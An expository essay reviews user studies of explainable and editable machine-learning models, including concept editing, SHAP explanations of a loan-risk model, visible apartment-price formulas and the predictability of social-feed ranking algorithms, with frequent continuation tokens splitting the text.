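A user usually edits a word's weight because of one message, but the weight is based on all of them. Suppose "season" really is twice as common in baseball messages as in hockey messages. Making it neutral helps with the hockey message on the screen but removes useful evidence about every other message that contains the word. Before the edit, a message containing "season" and a word favouring hockey by 3 to 2 had a 43% probability of being about hockey. After the edit, the sorter calculates 60% and files the message under hockey, even though most such messages are about baseball.

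Smith-Renner and colleagues cite earlier studies of personalised news and of sentiment analysis in which users' feedback lowered performance. Kulesza and colleagues also recognised this danger, so they gave EluciDebug an unlimited undo button, though it helps only users who notice that their feedback has made the system worse.

User feedback also helps less as models improve. In Smith-Renner's second experiment, the same kind of word feedback raised the better sorter's accuracy by only 1.4 points, compared with 9.7 for the weaker one. A careless edit can do more damage to a better sorter, because more of its predictions are already correct.

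### Editing concepts

Large neural networks have no list of word weights that a user could read. Concept bottleneck models are an attempt to provide something similar. They first detect concepts that people can name, then base the answer on those concepts alone. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes a skin-image model that mistakenly detects dots on unmarked skin. The user switches "dots" off, and the model recalculates its answer.

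Such an edit overrides one output and is not a lasting correction, because the detector will make the same mistake with the next image.

Concept editing has raised accuracy substantially in automated tests. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), strengthening the concepts that were present in each image raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from 81.7% to 87.1%. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a written description of the image as the editable layer. Adding one concept typical of the right answer raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the classes that the model most often got wrong. Both tests used the correct labels to choose the edits, whereas a real user would first have to find the mistake.

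People have had less success. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave such a model to 12 dermatology doctors and trainees. Seven of them made 93 edits in total, only 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis. In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model, and 23 of the 52 who could edit its concepts did so. The edits often made the concepts more accurate, but the model's answers mostly did not improve and sometimes got worse. The exception was a blackjack model that the researchers deliberately weakened. Furby and colleagues suspect that the models weighted the concepts differently than people would. If so, correcting a concept can push the model towards the wrong answer.

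A larger study gives a somewhat better picture. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) had 363 people judge whether emails were fraudulent and 342 people tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them.

| Support from the model | Emails judged correctly | Birds judged correctly |
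|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Participants edited wrongly detected concepts far more often than correct ones (33% against 5% for the birds), so they generally used the tool as intended. But editing gave no significant advantage over seeing the answer alone, and about a third of those who could edit never did. Excluding them raises the editing group's score on birds to 86%, just significantly better than the answer-only group's (p = .049), but this removes the less engaged participants from only one group. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference for emails, where people were more familiar with the task and the concepts, such as "time pressure", were vaguer.

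The last stage of these models had one weight for each of six concepts, so it was simple enough to work like EluciDebug, but participants couldn't edit the weights. Furby and colleagues mention earlier research that came closer by letting people permanently remove misleading concepts from a model. Removing the concepts people chose worked better than removing concepts at random and was only slightly less effective than retraining.

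### Corrections that last

Users who can't edit a model directly can still correct it by changing its training data. In *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), 70 healthcare workers and trainees tried to improve a program that predicted diabetes. They could drop a variable such as blood pressure, exclude patients outside a chosen range or accept automatic repairs, and the program then retrained its model. One group saw explanations of the training data, another saw the model's most important variables and rules, and a third saw both.

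The group with both achieved significantly higher accuracy than either of the others, and 89% of its 18 members improved the model. Yet the three groups did equally well on a test of understanding. Participants saw the new accuracy after every attempt and kept their best settings, so trial and error may explain part of the gain. Accuracy can also rise while predictions get worse for some patients, as might happen if a user excluded those over 80.

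All these explanations described the model as a whole. In interviews with 30 other healthcare workers, 16 found the explanations of the model not enough on their own and hard to act on, and 11 wanted explanations for individual patients as well.

Users can tell a language model what to do in writing. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, had 37 people who couldn't program build filters for unwanted YouTube comments in three ways: labelling examples, writing keyword rules and writing instructions for a late-2023 version of GPT-4. They had 15 minutes for each method. The researchers scored each filter against 100 comments that its builder had labelled beforehand.

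Written instructions generally produced better filters, mainly because they caught more of the unwanted comments, and took less time. But participants found labelling easiest when they had only a vague sense of what they disliked, and rules easiest when they wanted to block a specific topic. In an earlier experiment that Stumpf's slides summarise, people also understood rule-based explanations better than lists of keywords, which became confusing when the absence of a word counted as evidence.

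Some of EluciDebug's design carries over to written instructions. Users of the GPT-4 filter could see all their instructions, which applied to every comment, and could see which ones had removed a particular comment. They couldn't see how the model interpreted an instruction, and Wang and colleagues chose not to ask it for explanations because these can be inaccurate. A user of EluciDebug can work out what an edit to "season" will do, but a user of the GPT-4 filter has to run it to find out what a reworded instruction does.

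Perhaps for this reason, the filters often stopped improving within five minutes. When rewording didn't help, participants often pasted comments the filter had misjudged into their instructions as examples, or wrote instructions that looked like keyword rules. Newer models may follow instructions more closely, but users would still have to work out what they want and put it into words.

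## A loan-risk table with explained predictions

In EluciDebug, a word multiplied the odds by the same amount in every message, so users could apply what they had learned from one message to the next. In many other models, the effect of one fact depends on the others, so a correct explanation of one output can mislead a user about the next. One example is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, studied whether people without technical training could learn how a random forest behaves from explanations of individual outputs, and whether they would notice if they had not.

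Participants played private lenders on a crowd-lending site, rather than loan applicants, who may have a legal right to an explanation in Europe. A screen called SHAPTable showed them 16 loan requests, one per row, each with a predicted risk of default. A random forest predicted the risk from seven facts about the applicant, including credit history, gender and number of dependents. It was correct on 83% of the requests the researchers had held back from training.

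A cell was red if its fact raised the applicant's predicted risk and blue if it lowered the risk, with stronger colours for larger effects. Pointing at a cell showed the exact effect. For one applicant, having three or more dependents lowered the risk by 7 percentage points, relative to a base of 32%, the share of requests in the data that ended in default. Participants could also sort the rows, load another 16 requests, or invent an applicant and see what the model predicted.

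### How SHAP divides up a prediction

The colours came from SHAP, a widely used method. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based SHAP on the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP takes the difference between a model's prediction for one case and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the case's features.

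Imagine learning the facts about an applicant one at a time. Before the first fact, the best estimate of the prediction is the average. Each new fact moves the estimate, and SHAP credits the fact with the move. Because the size of the move depends on what is already known, SHAP averages it over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the credit for feature i, n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With seven features, there are 5,040 orders.

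A simple example is a model with only two features, a missed payment and self-employment. It predicts a risk of 80% if both are present and 20% otherwise. Each is present in half of all applicants, independently of the other, so a quarter of applicants have both and the average prediction is 35%.

Suppose an applicant has missed a payment and is self-employed. If the missed payment is considered first, the estimate rises from 35% to 50%, since half of the people with a missed payment are also self-employed. If it is considered second, the estimate rises from 50% to 80%. The missed payment adds 15 percentage points in one order and 30 in the other, an average of 22.5. The average for self-employment is the same.

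Now take an applicant who has missed a payment but isn't self-employed. If the missed payment is considered first, it again raises the estimate by 15 points. If it is considered second, it adds nothing, because ruling out self-employment has already lowered the estimate to its final 20%. Its average contribution is therefore 7.5 points. Not being self-employed lowers the estimate by 15 points when considered first and 30 when considered second, so its average contribution is -22.5 points.

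| Missed payment | Self-employed | Predicted risk | Credit for the payment feature | Credit for the employment feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 80% | +22.5 | +22.5 |
| Yes | No | 20% | +7.5 | -22.5 |
| No | Yes | 20% | -22.5 | +7.5 |
| No | No | 20% | -7.5 | -7.5 |

In every row, the two credits and the average of 35 add up to the prediction. But a missed payment gets three times as much credit in the first row as in the second. A lender who concludes from the first row that a missed payment always adds 22.5 points will be wrong about the second applicant, even though the explanation of the first prediction was correct.

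The credits also don't show what would happen if a fact changed. Without the missed payment, the first applicant's risk would fall from 80% to 20%. The second applicant's risk would stay the same, but the cell for their missed payment would be red too.

Simpler models avoid the problem. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent features, a feature's credit is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. If each dependent adds 2 points and applicants have one dependent on average, every applicant with three dependents gets +4 points for that feature.

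Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the only additive credits that meet three conditions. The credits must add up to the prediction, a feature missing from the input must get no credit, and a feature's credit must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The last condition, called consistency, compares two models on one input, so it does not guarantee that the same fact gets the same credit in two loan requests. Chromik and colleagues nevertheless took it to mean that users can compare contributions between requests. Those contributions are comparable in that they are all percentage points from the same base.

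### What participants thought they understood

The researchers recruited 40 people through a university mailing list and supervised them by video call. Another 107 people, all with at least an undergraduate degree, took part online without supervision. Most people in both groups said they had no practical knowledge of AI.

The online group first spent up to five minutes looking at predictions without colours. Everyone then had up to ten minutes with the full SHAPTable, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model behaved, took a test and saw their results. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A rating of 1 meant they could name the model's features, 4 meant they knew the features' relative importance, and 7 meant they knew the effect of each value and how values interact.

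Participants took a simulation test with eight questions. Six asked for the predicted risk of a new applicant, with five ranges to choose from, such as 0-20%. The other two asked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. Guessing would give 1.86 correct answers on average.

| | Supervised group | Online group |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
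| Rating after predictions with explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Rating after writing an account of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Rating after taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Rating after seeing the results | 3.73 | 3.64 |
| Correct answers out of 8 | 2.85 | 2.66 |

People felt that they understood the model better with explanations, but they got only about one more answer right than they would have by guessing. Their answers were on average about one range away from the right one, compared with 1.7 for random guesses, so they had learned something. Taking the test hardly affected their ratings of their own understanding. The online group's average rating dropped only when they saw how many answers they had got wrong, with 67% of participants lowering their rating.

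The explanations can't account for all of this overconfidence. The online group rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any coloured cells, already well above their final rating. The further rise to 4.75 may be partly due to seeing the predictions a second time, because no group had a second look without explanations. Since nobody took the test before seeing the colours, the study doesn't show whether the explanations made people better at predicting the model.

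The results screen may have made people too pessimistic. It showed them how many of their eight answers matched the model's, so an answer that was close still counted as wrong. Even online participants with five correct answers, far more than guessing would give, tended to lower their ratings.

The researchers could also have used other tests, such as counterfactual simulation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes this test, in which a person sees one case explained and then predicts what the model will do if part of that case changes. SHAPTable's users could practise this with invented applicants, but they weren't tested on it.

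### Making rules out of single cases

Six of the supervised participants thought aloud as they explored. They scanned the columns for patterns in the colours, and one said he was looking for "global heuristics that always apply". Another decided that credit history affected the prediction independently of everything else, then loaded more requests and found one that didn't fit.

Exceptions like this were useful. When participants saw an unusually strong colour, they often copied the applicant into the what-if row and changed one fact at a time. All six realised that the features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. They also found it hard to decide whether an odd case reflected a general rule or was an exception.

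Users made up short rules to remember what they had seen. One was that "self-employed in rural areas are high risk", which left out the effect of gender. Some assumed that having more dependents would always move the predicted risk in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it didn't. Several problems from the two-feature example are harder here, because a user has to work out from coloured cells which of six other features is changing the attribution for the seventh.

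The model was small. Five of its features had two possible values, one had three and one had four, so there were 384 possible applicants, enough to fill 24 screens of 16. A few minutes of browsing covered only some of them. The 16 rows were also a skewed sample, because the researchers chose equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions of high and low risk. Half the predictions on the screen were therefore wrong, compared with about one in six in the held-out data.

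More time might have helped. The online group spent an average of 3.8 minutes exploring the explanations, and the supervised group spent 9.8. The supervised group's answers were significantly closer to the model's, though on average they got only 0.19 more of them exactly right. One participant thought he would understand the model much better if he could repeat the whole procedure. But the two groups also differed in recruitment and supervision, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the extra time helped.

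SHAPTable also let people compare rows, sort them and run experiments, which a single local explanation does not allow. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, describes a 199-person online study of a university admissions model in which interactive displays improved understanding more than static ones did. Someone who sees one explained decision a day would probably find it even harder than SHAPTable's users did to learn the model's general behaviour.

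The experiment had no group that learned about the model as a whole. A short lesson on which features mattered most and which interacted might have improved predictions, but it might also have produced the same overconfidence. Some participants asked for information of this kind, namely examples of interactions and groups of similar applicants for whom the facts had consistent effects. The same survey mentions a study suggesting that a higher-level explanation before the detailed local ones could help people form more accurate mental models.

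### The illusion of explanatory depth

Chromik and colleagues took their procedure from the experiments in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) identified the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants in those experiments learned a seven-point scale and used it to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

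Rozenblit and Keil suggested several causes, and Chromik and colleagues expected to find two of them among SHAPTable's users. First, people remember an image of a thing and mistake it for knowledge of how the thing works. Second, people who can name a system's parts feel that they understand how the parts work together. A table that lists seven features and colours each one separately makes the second mistake easy, because no single cell shows how the features interact.

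People may also confuse a functional model with a structural one. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks of a wireless speaker "How does this work?" usually wants to know how to connect it, not to learn about radio waves. So a person who can operate a device may say they understand how it works. Chromik and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by defining three points on their scale, but SHAPTable's users did badly even on the functional question of what the model would predict.

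A newer paper, *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found in three preregistered studies that explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings of their own understanding of unrelated things. After trying to explain a zipper, people reported knowing less about how snow forms. Falling ratings are usually attributed to people discovering gaps in their knowledge of what they explained, but the supervised group's drop from 4.60 to 3.95 after writing about the loan model may instead reflect a more modest mood in general. The drop after the test results is better evidence of a mistaken belief, because by then people had seen their errors.

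Self-ratings can also stay the same while understanding improves. In *Better Together?* (2024), most of the AI novices rated their understanding of a system the same before and after seeing explanations of it, yet described in interviews how it had improved. The explanations had shown them how much there was to know, so they judged themselves more strictly the second time. If some of SHAPTable's users did the same, the ratings understate what they learned.

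In other experiments, explanations made the system itself look better. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) tested systems that answered questions about pictures and had a deliberate weakness with colour. People who saw explanations rated all of the systems' abilities higher, including colour recognition, although the researchers had expected explanations of the wrong answers to reveal the weakness. Overrating a system is arguably worse than overrating one's own understanding, since it hides where the system goes wrong.

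### Data scientists and the same tool

Technical training doesn't remove these problems. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists and machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. Both tools came with a tutorial and offered global as well as local explanations.

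The researchers planted faults in the data. For a tenth of the high earners, for example, they replaced the person's age with 38, the average, so that the model's predictions jumped at that age. Only 4 of the 11 participants raised any suspicion about this. One participant saw that age 38 had the strongest effect, couldn't think why, and concluded that it "makes sense". Another ran a statistical test, found that it agreed with SHAP about age, and was fully satisfied, although both results were accurate only about the altered data.

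On average, participants noticed 2.5 of six issues but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. They were more cautious about local explanations of mistakes. When asked to suggest improvements to the model from 20 misclassified people, 8 of the 11 recognised that this was too few to base suggestions on.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Across both tools, only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score in a local explanation measured, and 55% did not understand it at all. For the global chart of feature importance, the figures were 1.9% and 48%. Many confused the scores with the model's predictions.

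About half the respondents saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These respondents had less confidence in the model than the others, which is the right reaction. But they were just as confident that the explanations were reasonable, and they considered the model about as ready for use.

People who were more confident that they understood the charts also read them more accurately (r = .49), and those with more machine-learning experience were less willing to deploy the model. The experts were therefore overconfident to varying degrees, and less so with more experience.

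GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users and with less mental effort. A GAM is easier to generalise from, because a given age contributes the same amount to every person's prediction. This may not explain the result, however, since the survey asked people to read facts off charts, such as which feature was third most important, and the two kinds of chart looked different. The GAM is the simpler model, but the two were almost equally accurate on this task.

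### Reading too much into a general explanation

Global explanations lead to a similar mistake in the opposite direction. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed four kinds of explanation of a disease-risk model to 200 people, most of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only the first statement.

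| Explanation | Correct on the statement it settled |
|---|---|
| Map of predictions as two features vary | 85% |
| Chart of each feature's overall importance | 68% |
| Smallest change that would give a low-risk result | 53% |
| The model itself, as a formula or decision tree | 50% |

People did much worse on statements that the explanations did not give them enough information to judge. Even with the smallest-change explanation, which had the best result, only 39% recognised that they could not tell. The global importance chart showed how much the model relied on each feature, but not the direction of its effect. Participants still used it to judge whether a higher body-mass index would raise a person's predicted risk.

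All the explanations in this experiment were faithful to the models, so the errors came from how people read the explanations. Participants found the importance chart and the map easiest to understand, but both were more misleading than the smallest-change explanation. Participants who understood what an explanation showed were no better at recognising what it left out. With the importance chart, those who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who saw that it didn't follow.

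## Apartment prices and social feeds people tried to predict

SHAPTable's users had to infer how a random forest worked from coloured cells, because a random forest is too large to show in full. Smaller models can fit on a screen. People who see an entire model might learn to predict its outputs, and might then also notice when it goes wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments that tested both ideas. A total of 3,800 people in the United States estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula.

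### A formula for apartment prices

The apartments were real ones sold on New York's Upper West Side between 2013 and 2015, except for two that the researchers invented. Participants saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, distance from the subway, and number of bedrooms and bathrooms. One model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used all eight facts. Some participants saw the model's formula, while others saw only which facts it used and the price it predicted.

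The two-input formula was:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

One test apartment had one bathroom and 925 square feet. The formula gives 350,000 + 925,000 − 260,000 = $1,015,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.0 million. The apartment had sold for $925,000. Unlike in the random forest, each bathroom and each square foot always adds the same amount, so the same formula gives the model's prediction for any apartment. The visible formula was therefore a global explanation that was fully sound and complete.

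The first experiment split 1,250 participants into five groups of about 250, one of which had no model. Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the real price of each, and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, the groups with a model guessed the model's prediction, saw it, and then estimated the actual sale price. For ten of the twelve, the researchers chose ordinary apartments to which both models gave the same rounded price, so that the groups with a model differed only in what they saw of it.

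| Averages for the ten ordinary apartments | Error in guessing the model's price | Gap between own estimate and the model's price | Error in own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, formula visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, formula visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, formula hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, formula hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
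| No model | | | $331,000 |

The short formula made people much better at predicting the model, but the long one made them worse than people who saw no formula. Even the best group was off by $132,000 on a sum that could be calculated exactly, so many of its members were probably estimating.

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) found a similar effect of model size. In the study, 1,000 people were asked to work out the outputs of models that researchers usually consider readable, and to say how an output would change if the input changed slightly. People were less accurate when a model needed more operations.

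Being able to predict the apartment model did not help people use it better. The group with the short visible formula followed the model's prices no more closely than the group with the long hidden one (p = .5). All four groups with a model did better than the group without one. They would have done even better by copying the model, whose average error on these apartments was below $180,000.

The researchers had planned to compare only those two groups, and the full results are less clear. Across all four groups in the first experiment, people who could see a formula departed slightly further from the model's prices on ordinary apartments (p = .016). The third experiment used another measure, weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the model's. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a model price of $1,000,000 and settles on $920,000 has a weight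 of advice of 0.6. The planned comparison again found no significant difference, but across the four groups people who could see a formula moved further towards the model's price (p = .001). Seeing the formula may therefore affect how much people follow a model, but the direction of the effect differed between the two experiments.

### An apartment with three bathrooms

The last two apartments in the test had unusual layouts. The first was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms in 750 square feet. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-input formula priced it at $1,190,000. The second was made up, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula gives 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000, which participants saw as $1.5 million. It would price the same apartment with one bathroom at $816,000.

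During practice, every apartment with two bathrooms had at least two bedrooms and 1,300 square feet. The number of bathrooms was therefore a reasonable sign of a large home, and participants had no chance to learn that the model goes wrong when a small apartment has unusually many bathrooms.

People who could see the formula were worse at catching this mistake, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected them to be better. Their estimates for the invented apartment stayed closer to the model's price than those of people who couldn't see the formula (p = .003). The group that saw the short formula estimated $1.48 million on average, almost exactly the model's price, while the other three groups with a model averaged between $1.25 million and $1.38 million. A second experiment with 750 people, which divided all the prices by ten to bring them closer to typical American ones, had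 the same result (p < .001).

The real apartment gives weaker evidence. In both experiments, people who could see the formula estimated its price less accurately, but their estimates were not significantly closer to or further from the model's than other people's were. People who had any model did worse on this apartment than people who had none. The main finding therefore depends largely on one invented apartment, which has no true price to compare estimates against, though almost everyone would consider $1.5 million unreasonable for it.

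The people who couldn't see the formula also guessed that the model would predict a lower price, apparently because they assumed it would account for the odd layout. That assumption was wrong, but it led them to a more sensible estimate of the apartment's value than that of the people who could see the formula, who understood the model better.

### Was it information overload?

The researchers suggest two reasons for this result. The first is information overload, with the numbers on the screen drawing attention away from the apartment's layout. The second is anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay near a number that a person has just seen. In the first two experiments, people's guess at the model's price stayed on the screen while they estimated the sale price, so those who could predict the model well had a high number in front of them.

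The third experiment changed both conditions. Its 1,000 participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they knew there would be a model, and revised them afterwards. So they had already looked at each layout, and the number on the screen was their own first estimate. The disadvantage of a visible formula disappeared (p = .85 for the invented apartment).

The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-input model, no longer asked participants to guess the model's price. It included two unusual apartments, the invented one used earlier and another with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Half the participants saw a red warning above these apartments, which pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. Without the warning, people who could see the formula stayed closer to the model's excessive prices than people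 who could not, as before (p < .001 for both apartments). With the warning, estimates came down and the two groups no longer differed significantly.

The effect persisted without the guessing step, so anchoring on one's own guess can't be the whole explanation. The results fit information overload, but other explanations are possible. Some people may have noticed the third bathroom but trusted a formula that looked precise, and the warning would have helped them too, because it told them exactly where the problem was. The researchers did not record where people looked or what they were thinking. Overload should also get worse with more detail, yet in the first experiment the group with the shorter formula gave the estimates closest to the wrong price. The eight-input formula's poor results on ordinary apartments are better evidence that detail can get in the way.

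Someone looking for errors can still find them in a visible formula. The researchers invented the three-bathroom apartment because they could see from their formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. Their participants were estimating prices and had not been told to look for faults. But looking may not be enough, since the data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues studied missed most of the faults planted in their data, even though their task was to examine the model.

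Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend warning users about unusual cases, asking users for their own estimate before showing them the model's, and hiding the model's workings until users ask to see them. The researchers tested a warning written by people who already knew what the problem was. A deployed system would have to detect unusual cases by itself, and it would miss some.

### Predicting a social media feed

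The apartment experiments and the study by Slack and colleagues suggest that people can predict only small models. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned*, disagree. Most people could guess whether a large language model will label a post as political, though they know nothing about its billions of parameters. What matters, on this view, is whether the system's behaviour matches an idea that people already have. The theory is that people can predict an algorithm if, and only if, it meets three criteria:

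- Available: the idea behind it comes readily to mind. A feed that ranks posts by how often they contain words such as "I" and "my" fails, because few people would think of counting them.
- Compact: its behaviour forms a single idea. A feed fails if it ranks some posts by good writing and others by bad writing, depending on how many likes they have.
- Aligned: a person who applies the idea gets the same result as the algorithm. A feed that ranks posts by likes but swaps some of them at random fails.

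By the researchers' classification, each of these feeds meets the other two criteria.

They tested the theory on 1,250 people in the United States, assigning about 50 to each of 25 ranking algorithms. Participants saw a feed of political posts from Twitter/X, with dates and numbers of likes, replies, retweets and views. Half the posts came from the top eighth of the algorithm's ranking and half from the bottom eighth. Participants studied the feed for at least a minute, with no explanation of the ranking. They then saw ten pairs of new posts, chose which post in each pair the algorithm would rank higher, and learned whether they were right. Finally, they were tested on 30 more pairs without feedback, where guessing would get 50% right.

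Five algorithms met all three criteria. They ranked posts by likes, date, severe toxicity, writing quality, and how strongly they presented themselves as factual. Participants predicted these five correctly 85% of the time, compared with 54% for the other 20. Even the least predictable of the five had 79.6% correct answers, while the most predictable of the rest had 61.6%. The combination of all three criteria had a statistically significant effect, but no single criterion or pair did.

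The language model GPT-4o scored the posts for writing quality and factual presentation, and a neural network used in content moderation scored them for toxicity. People could predict these complex systems well, but their accuracy stayed within ten percentage points of chance on algorithms that did little more than count commas or first-person pronouns. Feeds ranked by a language model could also be hard to predict. When GPT-4o ranked posts by how much they mentioned time, a concept few people would expect in a political feed, accuracy was only slightly above 60%.

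These results are compatible with those of Slack and colleagues. The number of operations matters when people have to run a model in their heads. Participants in the feed study did not need to, because they could predict a toxicity ranking by judging for themselves which post was nastier.

They also learned a ranking in minutes without any explanation, whereas WordBot's players and AuPair's listeners had learned little from use alone. The ten practice pairs probably helped, since people found out immediately after each guess whether it was right. SHAPTable's loan model would have been harder to learn this way because, although its features were familiar, no single idea explained how they interacted.

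### Right answers from wrong mental models

After the test, participants described in their own words how they thought the feed worked. Those who had the rule exactly right predicted correctly 97.5% of the time, and those who were close did so 90% of the time. Applying the right rule was therefore easy, but finding it was hard, since only 133 of the 1,250 participants described it exactly or closely. Of these, 125 had one of the five predictable algorithms, and they made up about half of all participants who had one.

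Many of the others predicted well with a different rule. People whose feed ranked posts by likes often thought that retweets, replies or views also counted. This didn't make their predictions worse, because ranking the same pairs by any of those numbers always gave the same answer as likes. Ranking posts from least to most toxic matched the writing-quality algorithm on 85% of pairs. One participant put the shorter post first and was right 87% of the time, although the algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views.

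The apartment formula had the same weakness as these participants' mental models. Larger apartments usually have more bathrooms, and posts with more likes usually have more retweets, so a rule based on the wrong feature works until an unusual case in which the two don't match. A user who mistakenly thinks the feed favors posts with many retweets will misjudge a post that thousands of people liked and nobody shared.

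People also kept familiar ideas that didn't work. Of the participants whose algorithm ignored likes, views and similar numbers, 44% believed that it used them. More than 50 participants said they had added features to their explanation of the algorithm after a practice answer contradicted it. They rarely said how the features combined. Almost any ranking would have fitted an explanation such as "I think it had something to do with views, retweets and dates", so it was not much use for choosing between two posts.

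### Doubts about the three criteria

The researchers decided which algorithms met which criteria and explain each decision, but they did not check these decisions with participants. They suggest ways of doing so, such as asking people to list the rules they would expect, or comparing people's ratings of posts with the algorithm's. Some of the decisions are debatable. For instance, the researchers treated writing quality as a single idea, although their instructions to GPT-4o mentioned reasoning, clarity, length, jargon and factual content. Unusually few participants described the writing-quality algorithm exactly, compared with the other four predictable algorithms.

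Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that some of the algorithms were also contrived. One ranked posts by the proportion of odd digits in their numbers of likes, views and so on, which no platform would do and nobody would guess. Commercial feeds more often combine several familiar signals, and the researchers admit that they don't know how many it takes before a feed stops being compact. The wide gap between 61.6% and 79.6% may partly reflect a choice of clear cases. Each test pair also set a post from the top eighth of the ranking against one from the bottom eighth, which made it easier to order than two posts from the middle.

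In an earlier version of the study, people predicted one algorithm better than chance even though the researchers had classified it as not compact. The algorithm divided likes by views, and the researchers found that participants had been using other features that happened to correlate with this ratio. In a follow-up, they chose posts without those correlations, and accuracy fell. They then left the algorithm out of the final study, partly because they were no longer sure whether a ratio of two numbers counted as compact. They reported all of this, but a theory that claims to say exactly when people can predict an algorithm is hard to refute if researchers can decide afterwards that a difficult case was misclassified.

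Alignment raises a different problem because it is close to what the experiment measured. An algorithm is aligned if it gives the same answer as a person who applies the idea behind it, and the test counted how often people gave the same answer as the algorithm. If an algorithm swaps posts at random, even someone who knows the rule will get some pairs wrong. The results on availability and compactness are more informative, because people who would have agreed with an algorithm once they knew its rule still did badly if the rule was obscure or had several unrelated parts.

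### Predicting a system and catching its errors

Alignment also explains why people who can predict a system may not be able to say where it fails. Suppose a toxicity filter agrees with a user on 90 of every 100 posts. The user can predict the filter with 90% accuracy by assuming it will judge each post as they would. The ten wrong predictions are the posts on which the user and the filter disagree. Any mistakes by the filter that the user would recognise are among those ten, so the user will have predicted none of them.

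The user can still catch these mistakes by reading every post and comparing the filter's output with their own judgment, but then the filter saves them no work. The comparison also misses any post that both the user and the filter get wrong.

To know in advance which outputs to check, a user has to know the system's error boundary, meaning where it departs from the idea it seems to follow. The apartment model, for example, departs from sensible pricing in small homes with many bathrooms. A person can predict a model's ordinary behaviour very well without knowing this boundary. Popowski and colleagues agree that detecting errors is a different task from predicting ordinary behaviour, and that it often requires some knowledge of how the system works inside. They describe a feed that puts popular posts first and inappropriate ones further down. That description is enough for someone who browses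 for entertainment, but someone who writes about past self-harm to find others in recovery needs to know exactly what the feed treats as inappropriate.

Users sometimes need to know very little about a system to tell when to ignore its prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues describe the "broken leg problem" from research on decision-making. A model may predict very accurately how often people go to the cinema, but anyone who knows that it does not account for broken legs, and that a particular person has one, should ignore its prediction for that person that week. Participants who saw the two-input formula had the equivalent facts on their screens. The formula left out bedrooms, and the apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. In three of the four experiments, they still did worse on that apartment than people who could not see the formula, unless a warning pointed out the layout.

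## Diagnoses with highlighted X-rays

A doctor who gets a diagnosis from an AI system has to decide whether it is right about this patient. The doctor doesn't need to predict the system's output, which is already on the screen. Local explanations are meant for this situation, and regulators have placed some confidence in them. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, US Food and Drug Administration guidance asks developers to make a model's logic clear enough for clinicians to review.

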